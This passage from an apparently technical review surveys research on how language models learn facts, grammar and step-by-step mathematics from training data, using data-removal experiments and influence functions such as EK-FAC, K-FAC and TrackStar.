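*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, September 2026) separates some of these explanations. The researchers started with a small model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed 500 facts from the Persian text in different ways, then tested the model in Persian. Unlike the OLMo 2 experiments, this one covered all the Persian text the model was trained on.

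Each question had one right answer and four wrong ones. In the harder version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one. For a question about where an Iranian poet was born, for example, all the options might be Iranian cities, so the poet's name would be little help. In the easier version, the wrong answers were picked at random from other questions of the same kind.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy, similar options | Accuracy, random options |
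|---|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences with both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| No sentences with the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Random sentences removed, all relevant ones kept | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

When the answer options were similar, training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English model. Removing the sentences that mentioned both subject and answer eliminated about a third of that gain, and removing every sentence that mentioned the subject eliminated about two thirds. Removing almost as much text at random had no measurable effect (last row), so the loss came from the content of the removed sentences rather than their number.

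The model could have carried some of the surviving answers over from English, so Oji and colleagues looked at the facts that each model got wrong in English. On these, Persian accuracy was 32.1% with the complete text and 30.1% without the sentences that mentioned both names. It fell to 24.4%, about the same as for the English model, only when the subject was removed altogether. So most of what survived the narrower removal on these facts probably came from the Persian text. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned from neighbouring sentences. An article may name Albert Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton, and a search for sentences with both names would miss the second sentence. Nadkarni and colleagues removed whole documents, so missed neighbouring sentences cannot explain their result.

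Removing all mentions of a name might also lower accuracy because the model no longer recognizes the name in Persian. Oji and colleagues tested this by replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but no relevant facts. Accuracy with similar options dropped further, to 28.0%, so seeing the name did not help by itself. But when they phrased the test as questions and answers, the neutral sentences gave slightly better results than removal, so the further drop may depend on how the test is worded.

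The 32.4% that remained after removing the subject is above the English model's 26.0%, and much of this difference seems to come from English. When the model knew a fact in English but the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data, it did little better in Persian than a model without Persian training. When the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, it got about half of these facts right in Persian. A test in Persian alone would have made these answers look independent of any text about the subject, even though the model answered more accurately when the English text mentioned the subject more often.

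The subject's name also helped the model answer correctly. When the subject was Persian and the model knew the fact in English, it got 25.0% right in Persian with similar options and 55.2% with random ones. The first figure is based on only about 24 facts, but accuracy over all 500 facts also rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when the options were random. A correct answer after the supporting documents are removed is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the fact, unless the wrong options are equally plausible to someone who knows only the name.

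### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

If models learn facts partly from text that doesn't state them, the passages that most influence an answer should often be ones that don't state the fact. Chang and colleagues found this with their gradient method, TrackStar. For 5,415 facts, they searched all 365 million passages in their 8-billion-parameter model's training data.

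Mean reciprocal rank measures how well a method finds passages that state the fact. If the first such passage is third in the results, the score for that fact is 1/3, and the final score is the average over all facts. BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. But training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's top ten passages, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

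Poor passage choices only partly explain BM25's weaker influence. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues trained the model for one step on sentences that a dataset listed as stating the fact. This raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

Many of the passages that TrackStar ranks highest look like support for a guess. For example, the model correctly completed a statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, from which one can infer that he spoke Dutch. Among facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten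 passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Some of the rest were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded.

The extra training step measures what a passage can still add at the end of training, so these results do not establish that the model would have lost the answer without the passages TrackStar chose. If the model learned a fact from a passage early on, another step on that passage may add almost nothing. The test also suits gradient methods, because they estimate the effect of such a step. Even so, a simpler gradient method, without TrackStar's approximate Hessian or its scaling of gradients to the same length, chose passages that raised the probability by only 0.04 points.

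Other gradient methods have also had trouble finding the supporting text. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which Ruis and colleagues found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked passages stating the fact higher as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. They take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on direct evidence when they learn facts.

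## Grammar learned with and without examples of the construction

A model that has never read where a poet was born can at best guess, because her name doesn't determine her birthplace. Grammar is more regular. English speakers who have never come across "a beautiful five days" can still tell that it is acceptable and that "a five beautiful days" is not. Some linguists take this kind of knowledge as evidence that people are born knowing something about language. The alternative is that ordinary text contains enough clues. Researchers can test this by deleting every example of a construction from a language model's training text, retraining the model and seeing what it still gets right.

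### Minimal pairs and filtered corpora

The usual test of grammar is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible and of which only one is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". A language model assigns a probability to any sentence. It passes if it gives the grammatical sentence $x^+$ a higher probability than the ungrammatical sentence $x^-$, which makes the margin positive:

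$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-)$$

The standard collection, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, and guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote, and people checked the labels. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. One sentence begins "A lot of patients who can sell some couch". High accuracy on such pairs may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

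In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove every sentence that contains the tested construction and train a new model on the rest. This is group removal where the group is the direct evidence, so the new model has only indirect evidence to learn from. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), the filters for two constructions removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the corpus's sentences, even though the researchers designed them to err toward removing too much.

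In *Filtered Corpus Training*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed the relevant constructions for 15 BLiMP phenomena from Wikipedia text before training models on it. The models still learned the phenomena, and Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, describe the resulting drops in performance as generally modest. The models must therefore have learned from other sentences, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

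### A beautiful five days

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) looked for the sentences responsible for a model's grasp of phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Such phrases occur in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances (about 0.02%) in the 100-million-word training corpus. For each test phrase, the model had to prefer the correct version to four faulty ones. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out the article, the adjective or the number. Guessing would get all four comparisons right $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of the time.

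Models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70% of the time, and models trained without the 2,448 utterances passed 47%. The second group therefore kept roughly two thirds of the first group's advantage over guessing, without any direct evidence. Much simpler models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0% even with the full corpus, so counts of short word sequences cannot explain the result.

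Filters can miss examples, so Misra and Mahowald also tested how much models could learn from a few stray ones. They rearranged 300 of the phrases into an order that English doesn't allow, and the models' scores on that order barely changed. In another version they rearranged all of the phrases, producing sequences like "ninety whopping a pages". The resulting models scored 37% on this order and about 43% on the real English order, even though they had seen only the rearranged phrases in training. They evidently learned the English order from something else in the corpus.

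To find out which other sentences helped the models learn the phrases, the researchers removed several kinds from the training text along with the phrases themselves. Without wording that treats a plural amount as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go", the models rated the unseen phrases as considerably less natural. Removing a larger amount of text at random had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" made almost no difference, even though they look more like the unseen phrases.

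Part of the support came from a shallower pattern in which words follow "a" or "an". Adjectives do so about 15 times as often as numbers, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When Misra and Mahowald evened out these frequencies, the ratings of the unseen phrases also dropped. The simple word-sequence models showed this effect too, but almost none of the others.

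Removing the related sentences did much less harm when the phrases themselves stayed in the corpus. Direct and indirect evidence could partly substitute for each other, like the two limes in the nearest-neighbour example.

These tests cover only the form of the phrase. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) also tested meaning, using the expression "let alone", as in "he can't boil an egg, let alone roast a duck". Models trained on the same kind of corpus showed sensitivity to the expression's form but not to its meaning, which requires the second activity to be more demanding than the first.

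### Teaching a model an invented word

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, got a more negative result by adding evidence instead of removing it. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text and trained a small model on the mixture. If we write "wug" for one of the invented words, the model might have to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself", which it can do only if it has learned that this wug is female. The researchers compared three kinds of inserted sentence:

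- the correct test sentence itself
- a sentence with the same structure but other words, such as "wug is painting herself"
- a sentence with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work"

Each kind of training sentence appeared up to 100 times. Repeating the test sentence generally raised accuracy. Sentences with the same structure raised it more slowly for four of the seven phenomena and failed to teach the other three. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and for transitive verbs they made accuracy much worse. In that test, the model had to prefer "some trees wugged the car" to "some trees wugged" after training on sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug". In the training sentence, "what" is the object of "wug", but the model seems to have learned only that nothing comes after "wug".

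Oba and colleagues count only the test sentence itself as direct evidence. Most filtered-corpus studies would also count sentences like "wug is painting herself", which contain the tested construction, and would remove them. By that broader definition, the model sometimes failed to learn even from direct evidence.

The result conflicts less with the filtered-corpus studies than it first appears to. Misra and Mahowald tested whether models accept familiar words in an unfamiliar pattern, while Oba and colleagues tested whether a model could infer the gender, number or grammatical type of an unfamiliar word in patterns it had already seen many times in Wikipedia. The invented words were also bare symbols with no endings. When the researchers replaced them with pronounceable words that took a normal plural -s, the models scored 81% to 91% on three agreement tests without any inserted sentences,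 compared with 47% to 62% for the bare symbols. The models could apply agreement to new words as long as the ending showed whether the word was plural.

### Using influence functions to find indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might matter before they could remove them. For the same 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied, Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find such sentences without guessing first. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, varying only the initial parameters.

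An influence function needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, which accuracy does not. Dai and colleagues therefore used a loss based on the margin:

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

If the model assigns both sentences the same probability, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If it assigns the grammatical sentence 20 times the probability of the other, the margin is about 3 and the loss is 0.05. The gradient shrinks similarly as the margin grows, so the calculation gives most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

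For each phenomenon, they computed this loss on up to 500 minimal pairs and kept the other pairs for testing. They ranked every training sentence by its estimated influence on the loss, using EK-FAC. From the ranking they dropped the sentences that contained the construction, according to Patil and colleagues' filters, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. Finally, they removed these 60,000 sentences from the corpus and retrained each model from the same initial parameters, with the remaining sentences in the same order.

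They compared this with removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and with removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to BM25. These are the average accuracies on the held-out pairs for eight of the phenomena:

| Grammatical sentence (and the error) | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Similar vocabulary removed | Indirect evidence removed |
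|---|---|---|---|---|
| There aren't many lights darkening (all lights) | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Carl cures those horses (that horses) | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't appear (don't) | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Only Bill would ever complain (Even Bill) | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him (himself) | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
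| Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves (herself) | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
| Should I ever join? (I should ever join) | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered performance more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences with similar vocabulary usually had little effect, so shared words do not explain the result.

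The losses were also fairly specific. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on each of the others by a median of only 0.3. Related phenomena shared more of their evidence. The indirect evidence for agreement in "those horses" overlapped by 38% with the evidence for agreement across an adjective, as in "those lucky guys". Removing either set lowered accuracy on the other phenomenon by about 8 points.

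### The comparison with direct evidence

For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 of those sentences. This lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. For example, with verbs that must agree with a subject across a relative clause, as in "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", accuracy was 69.1% after removing direct evidence and 64.2% after removing indirect evidence.

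However, the comparison favours the indirect evidence. The researchers removed indirect sentences chosen for their high influence but direct ones chosen at random, and much of the direct evidence often remained. For "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", they removed only 13% of the direct evidence.

Direct evidence was overrepresented among the most influential sentences. For sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening", it made up 1.2% of the corpus, but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences and 15% of the top 60,000. It made up most of the top 100 in four of the 15 phenomena. Across the phenomena, its share of the top 60,000 had a median of 5.7% and a maximum of 34%. However, a list that long would include many indirect sentences in any case, because some constructions have only a few hundred direct examples in the whole corpus.

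When Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence from the corpus, they left the direct evidence in. Their experiment shows that the indirect sentences help a model that also sees the construction. It doesn't show that a model relies on them when the construction is missing, because testing that would require removing both kinds of evidence.

### What the indirect evidence looks like

To describe the 60,000 sentences, Dai and colleagues broke each filter into its structural conditions. The filter for "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" requires a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", meets only the first condition, so its structural match is one half.

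On this measure, the indirect evidence matched the construction a median of 4.7 times as well as the random sentences did across 11 phenomena, with a range of 1.3 to 62. In the other four phenomena, partial matches were either impossible or almost universal. In vocabulary, the indirect evidence was only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test pairs as the random sentences were.

Some of this evidence is less indirect than its name suggests. For agreement like "those horses", the filter removes a sentence only if its noun is on a list of nouns used in the test. One influential sentence that remained ends with "compete with those products", which is the same construction with an unlisted noun. The filters for passives and for one kind of subject-verb agreement work the same way. In these cases, the experiment tests whether a model can extend a construction to other words, which is a much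 smaller step than learning a construction it has never seen.

### Accuracies below chance

The largest losses were mostly on phenomena that the models had not learned well. Across the 15 phenomena, the rank correlation between accuracy with the full corpus and the size of the extra loss was −0.78. In the seven phenomena where the original models scored above 85%, the extra loss was between 3.2 and 11.7 points.

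The five largest losses also left accuracy below 50%, in two cases below 7%. A model that had only lost its knowledge of a construction would get about half the pairs right by chance. Scoring 6% means consistently preferring the ungrammatical sentence, so the removal must have changed some other preference that happens to separate the two sentences. Dai and colleagues suggest that for poorly learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences tied to the wording of the templates. The held-out pairs can't rule this out, because they come from the same templates as the pairs used to find the evidence. The smaller losses on well-learned phenomena are therefore better evidence about grammar than the largest ones.

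The exception is the construction in "Only Bill would ever complain", on which the models scored 82% with the full corpus and 42% without the indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can score well even when its knowledge is fragile.

### Looking for a set of sentences already known to matter

Sentences that merely resemble a construction might rank highly because they help the model, or because the influence estimates are wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates on constructions that a model had demonstrably learned from a known set of sentences. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the construction. For each minimal pair that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

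Their largest models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than in the other grammar experiments. These are the results at that size, with K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, as the influence method:

| Grammatical sentence (and the error) | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, construction removed | Share of top ten containing the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars (all cars) | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
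| I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

For three of the four constructions, the second model did about as well as guessing or worse. "There are few cars" was the exception, perhaps because the filter missed about a fifth of the examples in a hand-checked sample. The result in the second row is less certain than the others because it is based on 100 test pairs, not 1,000.

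Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one. K-FAC did best on all four constructions. TrackStar found 20% for reflexives and 15% for the "which" questions, while a method that compares gradients without correcting for curvature found 12% and 37%. Without the subtraction, K-FAC did much worse on reflexives and on words like "anymore". This limits K-FAC's practical use, because someone tracing an ordinary output has no ungrammatical version to compare it with.

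Plain text search (BM25) beat all three influence methods on reflexives. A reflexive pronoun appeared in 100% of BM25's top ten results, compared with 30% of K-FAC's. But the test almost guarantees this, because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". The subtraction therefore leaves BM25 searching for sentences with "himself", and the removed set was all sentences with a reflexive pronoun. BM25 matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two constructions.

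The 30% may also understate how well K-FAC works. Most of the sentences that lacked the construction contained some related cue. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model connect "boy" with "himself". The test counts such sentences as misses, although Dai and colleagues' retraining shows that sentences of this general kind can matter. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these particular sentences, so it is unknown how many of them helped.

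The choice of test pairs is also somewhat noisy. The researchers trained each model only once, and on 103 reflexive pairs the model trained without reflexives was right and the full model was wrong. Some of the 354 pairs that changed in the expected direction probably also changed by chance, and there may be no training sentences responsible for those changes.

When K-FAC did find sentences with the construction, they usually contained the same word as the test sentence. In 96% of the reflexive sentences it found, the pronoun matched the one in the test sentence, so examples with "themselves" rarely ranked highly for a sentence with "himself". For words like "anymore" and "ever", the match rate was 79%. This suggests the models learned these constructions partly word by word.

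### The same test on facts

Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the test with facts, using a model trained on Wikipedia. They removed sentences that mention both names in a fact, and sentences that mention only one of them if that name is not too common. The queries were the 261 facts that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without those sentences did not.

Influence functions did worse on facts than on most of the grammar. Only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of the rest had the right relation but the wrong names, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about France. Overlapping with these groups, 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives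 a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

Sentences with one name are far more common than sentences with both, so one would expect to find many of them. Some probably help, as the OLMo 2 experiments suggest. The queries are also less reliable here than for grammar. After the removal, the model lost 261 facts but went from wrong to right on 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to weaker competition between answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model might name Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. But differences between single training runs could produce both losses and gains.

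### What counts as an unseen construction

The grammar studies removed very different sentences from their training data, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about whether a model needs examples of a construction. Sindlinger and colleagues and Patil and colleagues tested reflexives on the same set of pairs from BLiMP. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun, so the model they trained on the remaining text never saw the word "himself" and had little basis for learning that it goes with "boy". Patil and colleagues removed only reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, which make up about 0.01% of their corpus. Their model still saw thousands of ordinary reflexives and, separately, many subjects with relative clauses, and it had to combine the two to judge the test sentences.

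Calling a construction "unseen" is therefore not very informative without also describing what remained in the training text. Misra and Mahowald's filtered corpus contained no exact matches for "a beautiful five days", but it did contain tens of thousands of related phrases like "a few days", and the models' ratings dropped when these were removed too. The models had learned something more general than a list of phrases, since they applied it to a pattern they had never seen. But they had learned it from particular kinds of sentence, and a model can be expected to handle a new construction this way only if its training text contains enough related constructions.

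## Documents that influence step-by-step mathematics in large language models

A language model that solves 5x + 21 = 91 may never have read that equation, but it has probably read many solutions to similar ones. Researchers have used influence functions to study whether models learn a method from such documents or retrieve answers from them. For a few simple kinds of problem, the evidence favours learning a method, though some of it may reflect the layout of the solutions more than the calculation.

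### Models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues provided the first evidence on large models in 2023, when they used EK-FAC to study four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included facts, famous quotations, code and arithmetic. In most experiments, they scored at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of the 10 million sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence was concentrated, but that 1% was still 100,000 sequences. Scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training set would raise the probability of the output by about 11%. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the outputs drew on many training examples. The exceptions were famous quotations,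 for which the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same text as the output.

Two queries illustrate how the influential text became more abstract as models grew. The first query, from a set of school-level mathematics problems called GSM8K, was a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, a leading passage came from a lawsuit about an elevator accident and mentioned a different kind of clip. For the largest, the top passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls. The second query was a search algorithm in which the researchers had disguised the variable names. The smallest model's list included text that repeated the letters A, B and C, while the largest model's included the same algorithm in another programming language.

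This pattern does not mean that small models look up answers and large ones reason, because the small model's passages only shared words with the query and were no closer to the answer. The pattern also did not extend to simple facts, for which the influential passages often contained the needed information even in the smallest model. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding by Chang and colleagues that passages stating a fact ranked higher in larger models. The pattern is also a qualitative finding. Grosse and colleagues chose some passages because they were interesting and set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens.

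The researchers also found that word order mattered a great deal. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia. Sentences that put his name first had much less influence, and mentioning the presidency in them made no difference. Reversing the order of English sentences and their Chinese translations had a similar effect. But influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so a model might still learn to generalize across word orders during training.

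### Eighty questions and five million documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to mathematics more systematically. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest. Each got half of the factual questions right.

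The reasoning questions came from tasks that each model could do at least 80% of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points for the same 20 pairs of points. The 7B model also did 20 two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved 20 linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole written solution.

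They scored 5 million documents, with 2.5 billion tokens in total, drawn evenly from the whole course of pretraining. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each document's influence by the information in the answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{estimated increase in } \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}$$

The denominator is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the model gives an answer a probability of one in a thousand, the answer contains 6.9 nats, and if the probability is one in a million, it contains 13.8. A document that adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each answer scores about 0.0014 for the first and 0.0007 for the second.

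### Questions that share influential documents

If a model has learned a method from certain documents, those documents should help with every question that requires the method. Ruis and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly the 5 million scores for one question correlated with those for another. With so many documents, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance.

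For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. Ruis and colleagues also counted the pairs in each group that correlated more strongly than any of the group's questions did with comparison questions of another kind:

| Model and task | Pairs above the comparison level | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, two-step sums | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
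| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| 7B, facts | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| 35B, facts | 0 of 780 | – |

Ruis and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by the questions and answers simply looking alike. They wrote control questions that resembled the real ones but needed no calculation, such as one that gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope. For the 7B model, the scores for this control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

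These controls rule out shared topics and wording better than they rule out shared layout. An answer that only repeats −22 contains no calculation, so it looks quite different from a worked solution. The individual pairs suggest that layout matters. For the 35B model, two slope questions whose solutions differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. For the 7B model, two slope questions had solutions with the same steps and the same answer, but one solution had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. The most strongly correlated factual questions, at 0.63, asked for the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly's larva. They share no method, but both answers were short sentences ending in a word in quotation marks.

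Ruis and colleagues accept that layout explains some of the correlations and that superficial features explain most of those for linear equations. They argue that layout can't explain all the correlations, because two control questions with very different answers still correlated at 0.35. But those two questions don't share a calculation either, so their correlation is evidence of some cause other than a shared method. Separating method from layout would require solutions that present the same calculation in different layouts and different calculations in the same layout.

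### Less influence from each document

The documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their total influence varied less from question to question. Both differences were larger in the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason and rely less on each one.

The scores support this only weakly, partly because of how the researchers normalized them. Suppose a solution has four steps of 3 nats each, and a document adds 0.03 to the log-probability of one step. Its score is 0.03/12, or 0.0025. If that step were the whole answer, the score would be 0.03/3, or 0.01. A document that helps with one step therefore scores lower on a longer solution, even if the model relies on it just as much for that step.

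The control questions also had larger and more variable influences than the reasoning questions, even though the prompts for the control questions contained the answers. High scores are therefore not a reliable sign that a model is retrieving facts from its training data. A model may also depend heavily on a group of similar documents even if each one has little influence, as with the two limes in the nearest-neighbour example. Thousands of pages with worked slope problems could produce this pattern.

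### Answers and methods in the top documents

Ruis and colleagues then read the highest-ranked documents, with help from a larger language model. Among the 500 most influential documents, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the 7B model, each time spread over separate documents, and never for the 35B model.

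This contrast would mean little if the sample did not contain the reasoning answers at all, so the researchers searched more of it. For the 7B model, they found 43 documents with the answer to a single reasoning step, and 9 of these were in the top 0.02% of the ranking. Documents with the answer ranked that high more often for facts (35 of 73), but 9 of 43 is still far more than chance would produce. This doesn't show that the model copied those steps, because pages full of sums may rank highly for arithmetic questions whether or not they contain the right sum.

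There is less evidence for slopes and linear equations. For the 35B model, the search found only seven documents with the answer to a step, and four were in the top 0.02%. An exact solution to a slope problem with arbitrary two-digit coordinates is unlikely to appear in any sample of this size, so its absence from the top 500 is not very informative.

The most influential documents often contained the method. For questions about slopes, Ruis and colleagues found documents that gave the formula, or code that implemented it, in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. Only eight such documents account for all 20 questions with the 35B model, so the results for different questions are not independent. But this overlap is what one would expect if the model learned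 a method from those documents. Similarly, a page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums.

The correlation between the two models' document scores averaged only 0.02 across the 36 questions that both models answered. It was only 0.19 for a question about the capital of Belgium, even though both gave the same answer. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the finding that larger models use more abstractly related text, but noise in the estimates would also lower the correlation. Either way, a list of influential documents for one model may not apply to another, even if both were trained on the same data.

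### The role of code

Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was 50 times as common among the top documents for the 7B model's reasoning questions as in the training data, and 62 times as common for the 35B model. Documents from other code sources were about twice as common among the top documents as in the training data.

Code was just as overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence, which lower the probability of the model's answer, as among those with the most positive influence. Code and StackExchange were also overrepresented for the control questions, which need no reasoning. Code therefore affects these answers strongly in both directions, but this doesn't show that it makes models better at mathematics.

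Studies that vary the training data are a better test of whether code helps. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which adding code improved reasoning. After dividing the training data into finer categories, however, it attributes improvement more to structured reasoning in the text, which it calls "cognitive scaffolding", than to code itself.

### From influence scores to procedural knowledge

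Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedural knowledge (how to reach a solution) from documents that contain similar reasoning. They present evidence for this but don't claim to have proved it, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve solutions.

One objection is that the 5 million documents are only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. The low scores for reasoning would then be misleading. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that the scores correlate within tasks, and that the control questions don't show the same pattern. They also think it unlikely that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their reply is good for two-step arithmetic but less convincing for linear equations, where they attribute most of the correlation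 to superficial features.

The scores also cover only the network's multilayer perceptron layers and treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, as fixed. The numbers in a solution seemed to have little effect on the correlations, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention may determine those numbers. If so, the scores may mostly reflect how the models learned to write the text around the numbers, rather than how they learned to calculate them.

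The analysis also leaves out fine-tuning data. The answers came from models that Cohere had trained further to follow instructions, but the researchers scored only pretraining documents, using the original versions of the models. The models may have learned to set out solutions step by step partly from the instruction data, although Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which such fine-tuning mainly strengthened abilities that models already had.

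Nobody removed the influential documents and repeated the pretraining. To show that the scores can identify data that matters for accuracy, Ruis and colleagues ran a removal test on fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires subtraction or counting, and on 10,000 from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They then removed examples in three different ways and fine-tuned the model again, five times for each. These are the average accuracies on the 50 questions they had used to compute the scores:

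| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by comparing gradients | Chosen by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from DROP | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 2,500 from RACE | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Using the scores clearly turned up useful examples. But the model saw these examples just once, at the very end of training, when influence estimates tend to be most accurate. The test is therefore only limited evidence that scores are accurate for documents from early in pretraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's training data.

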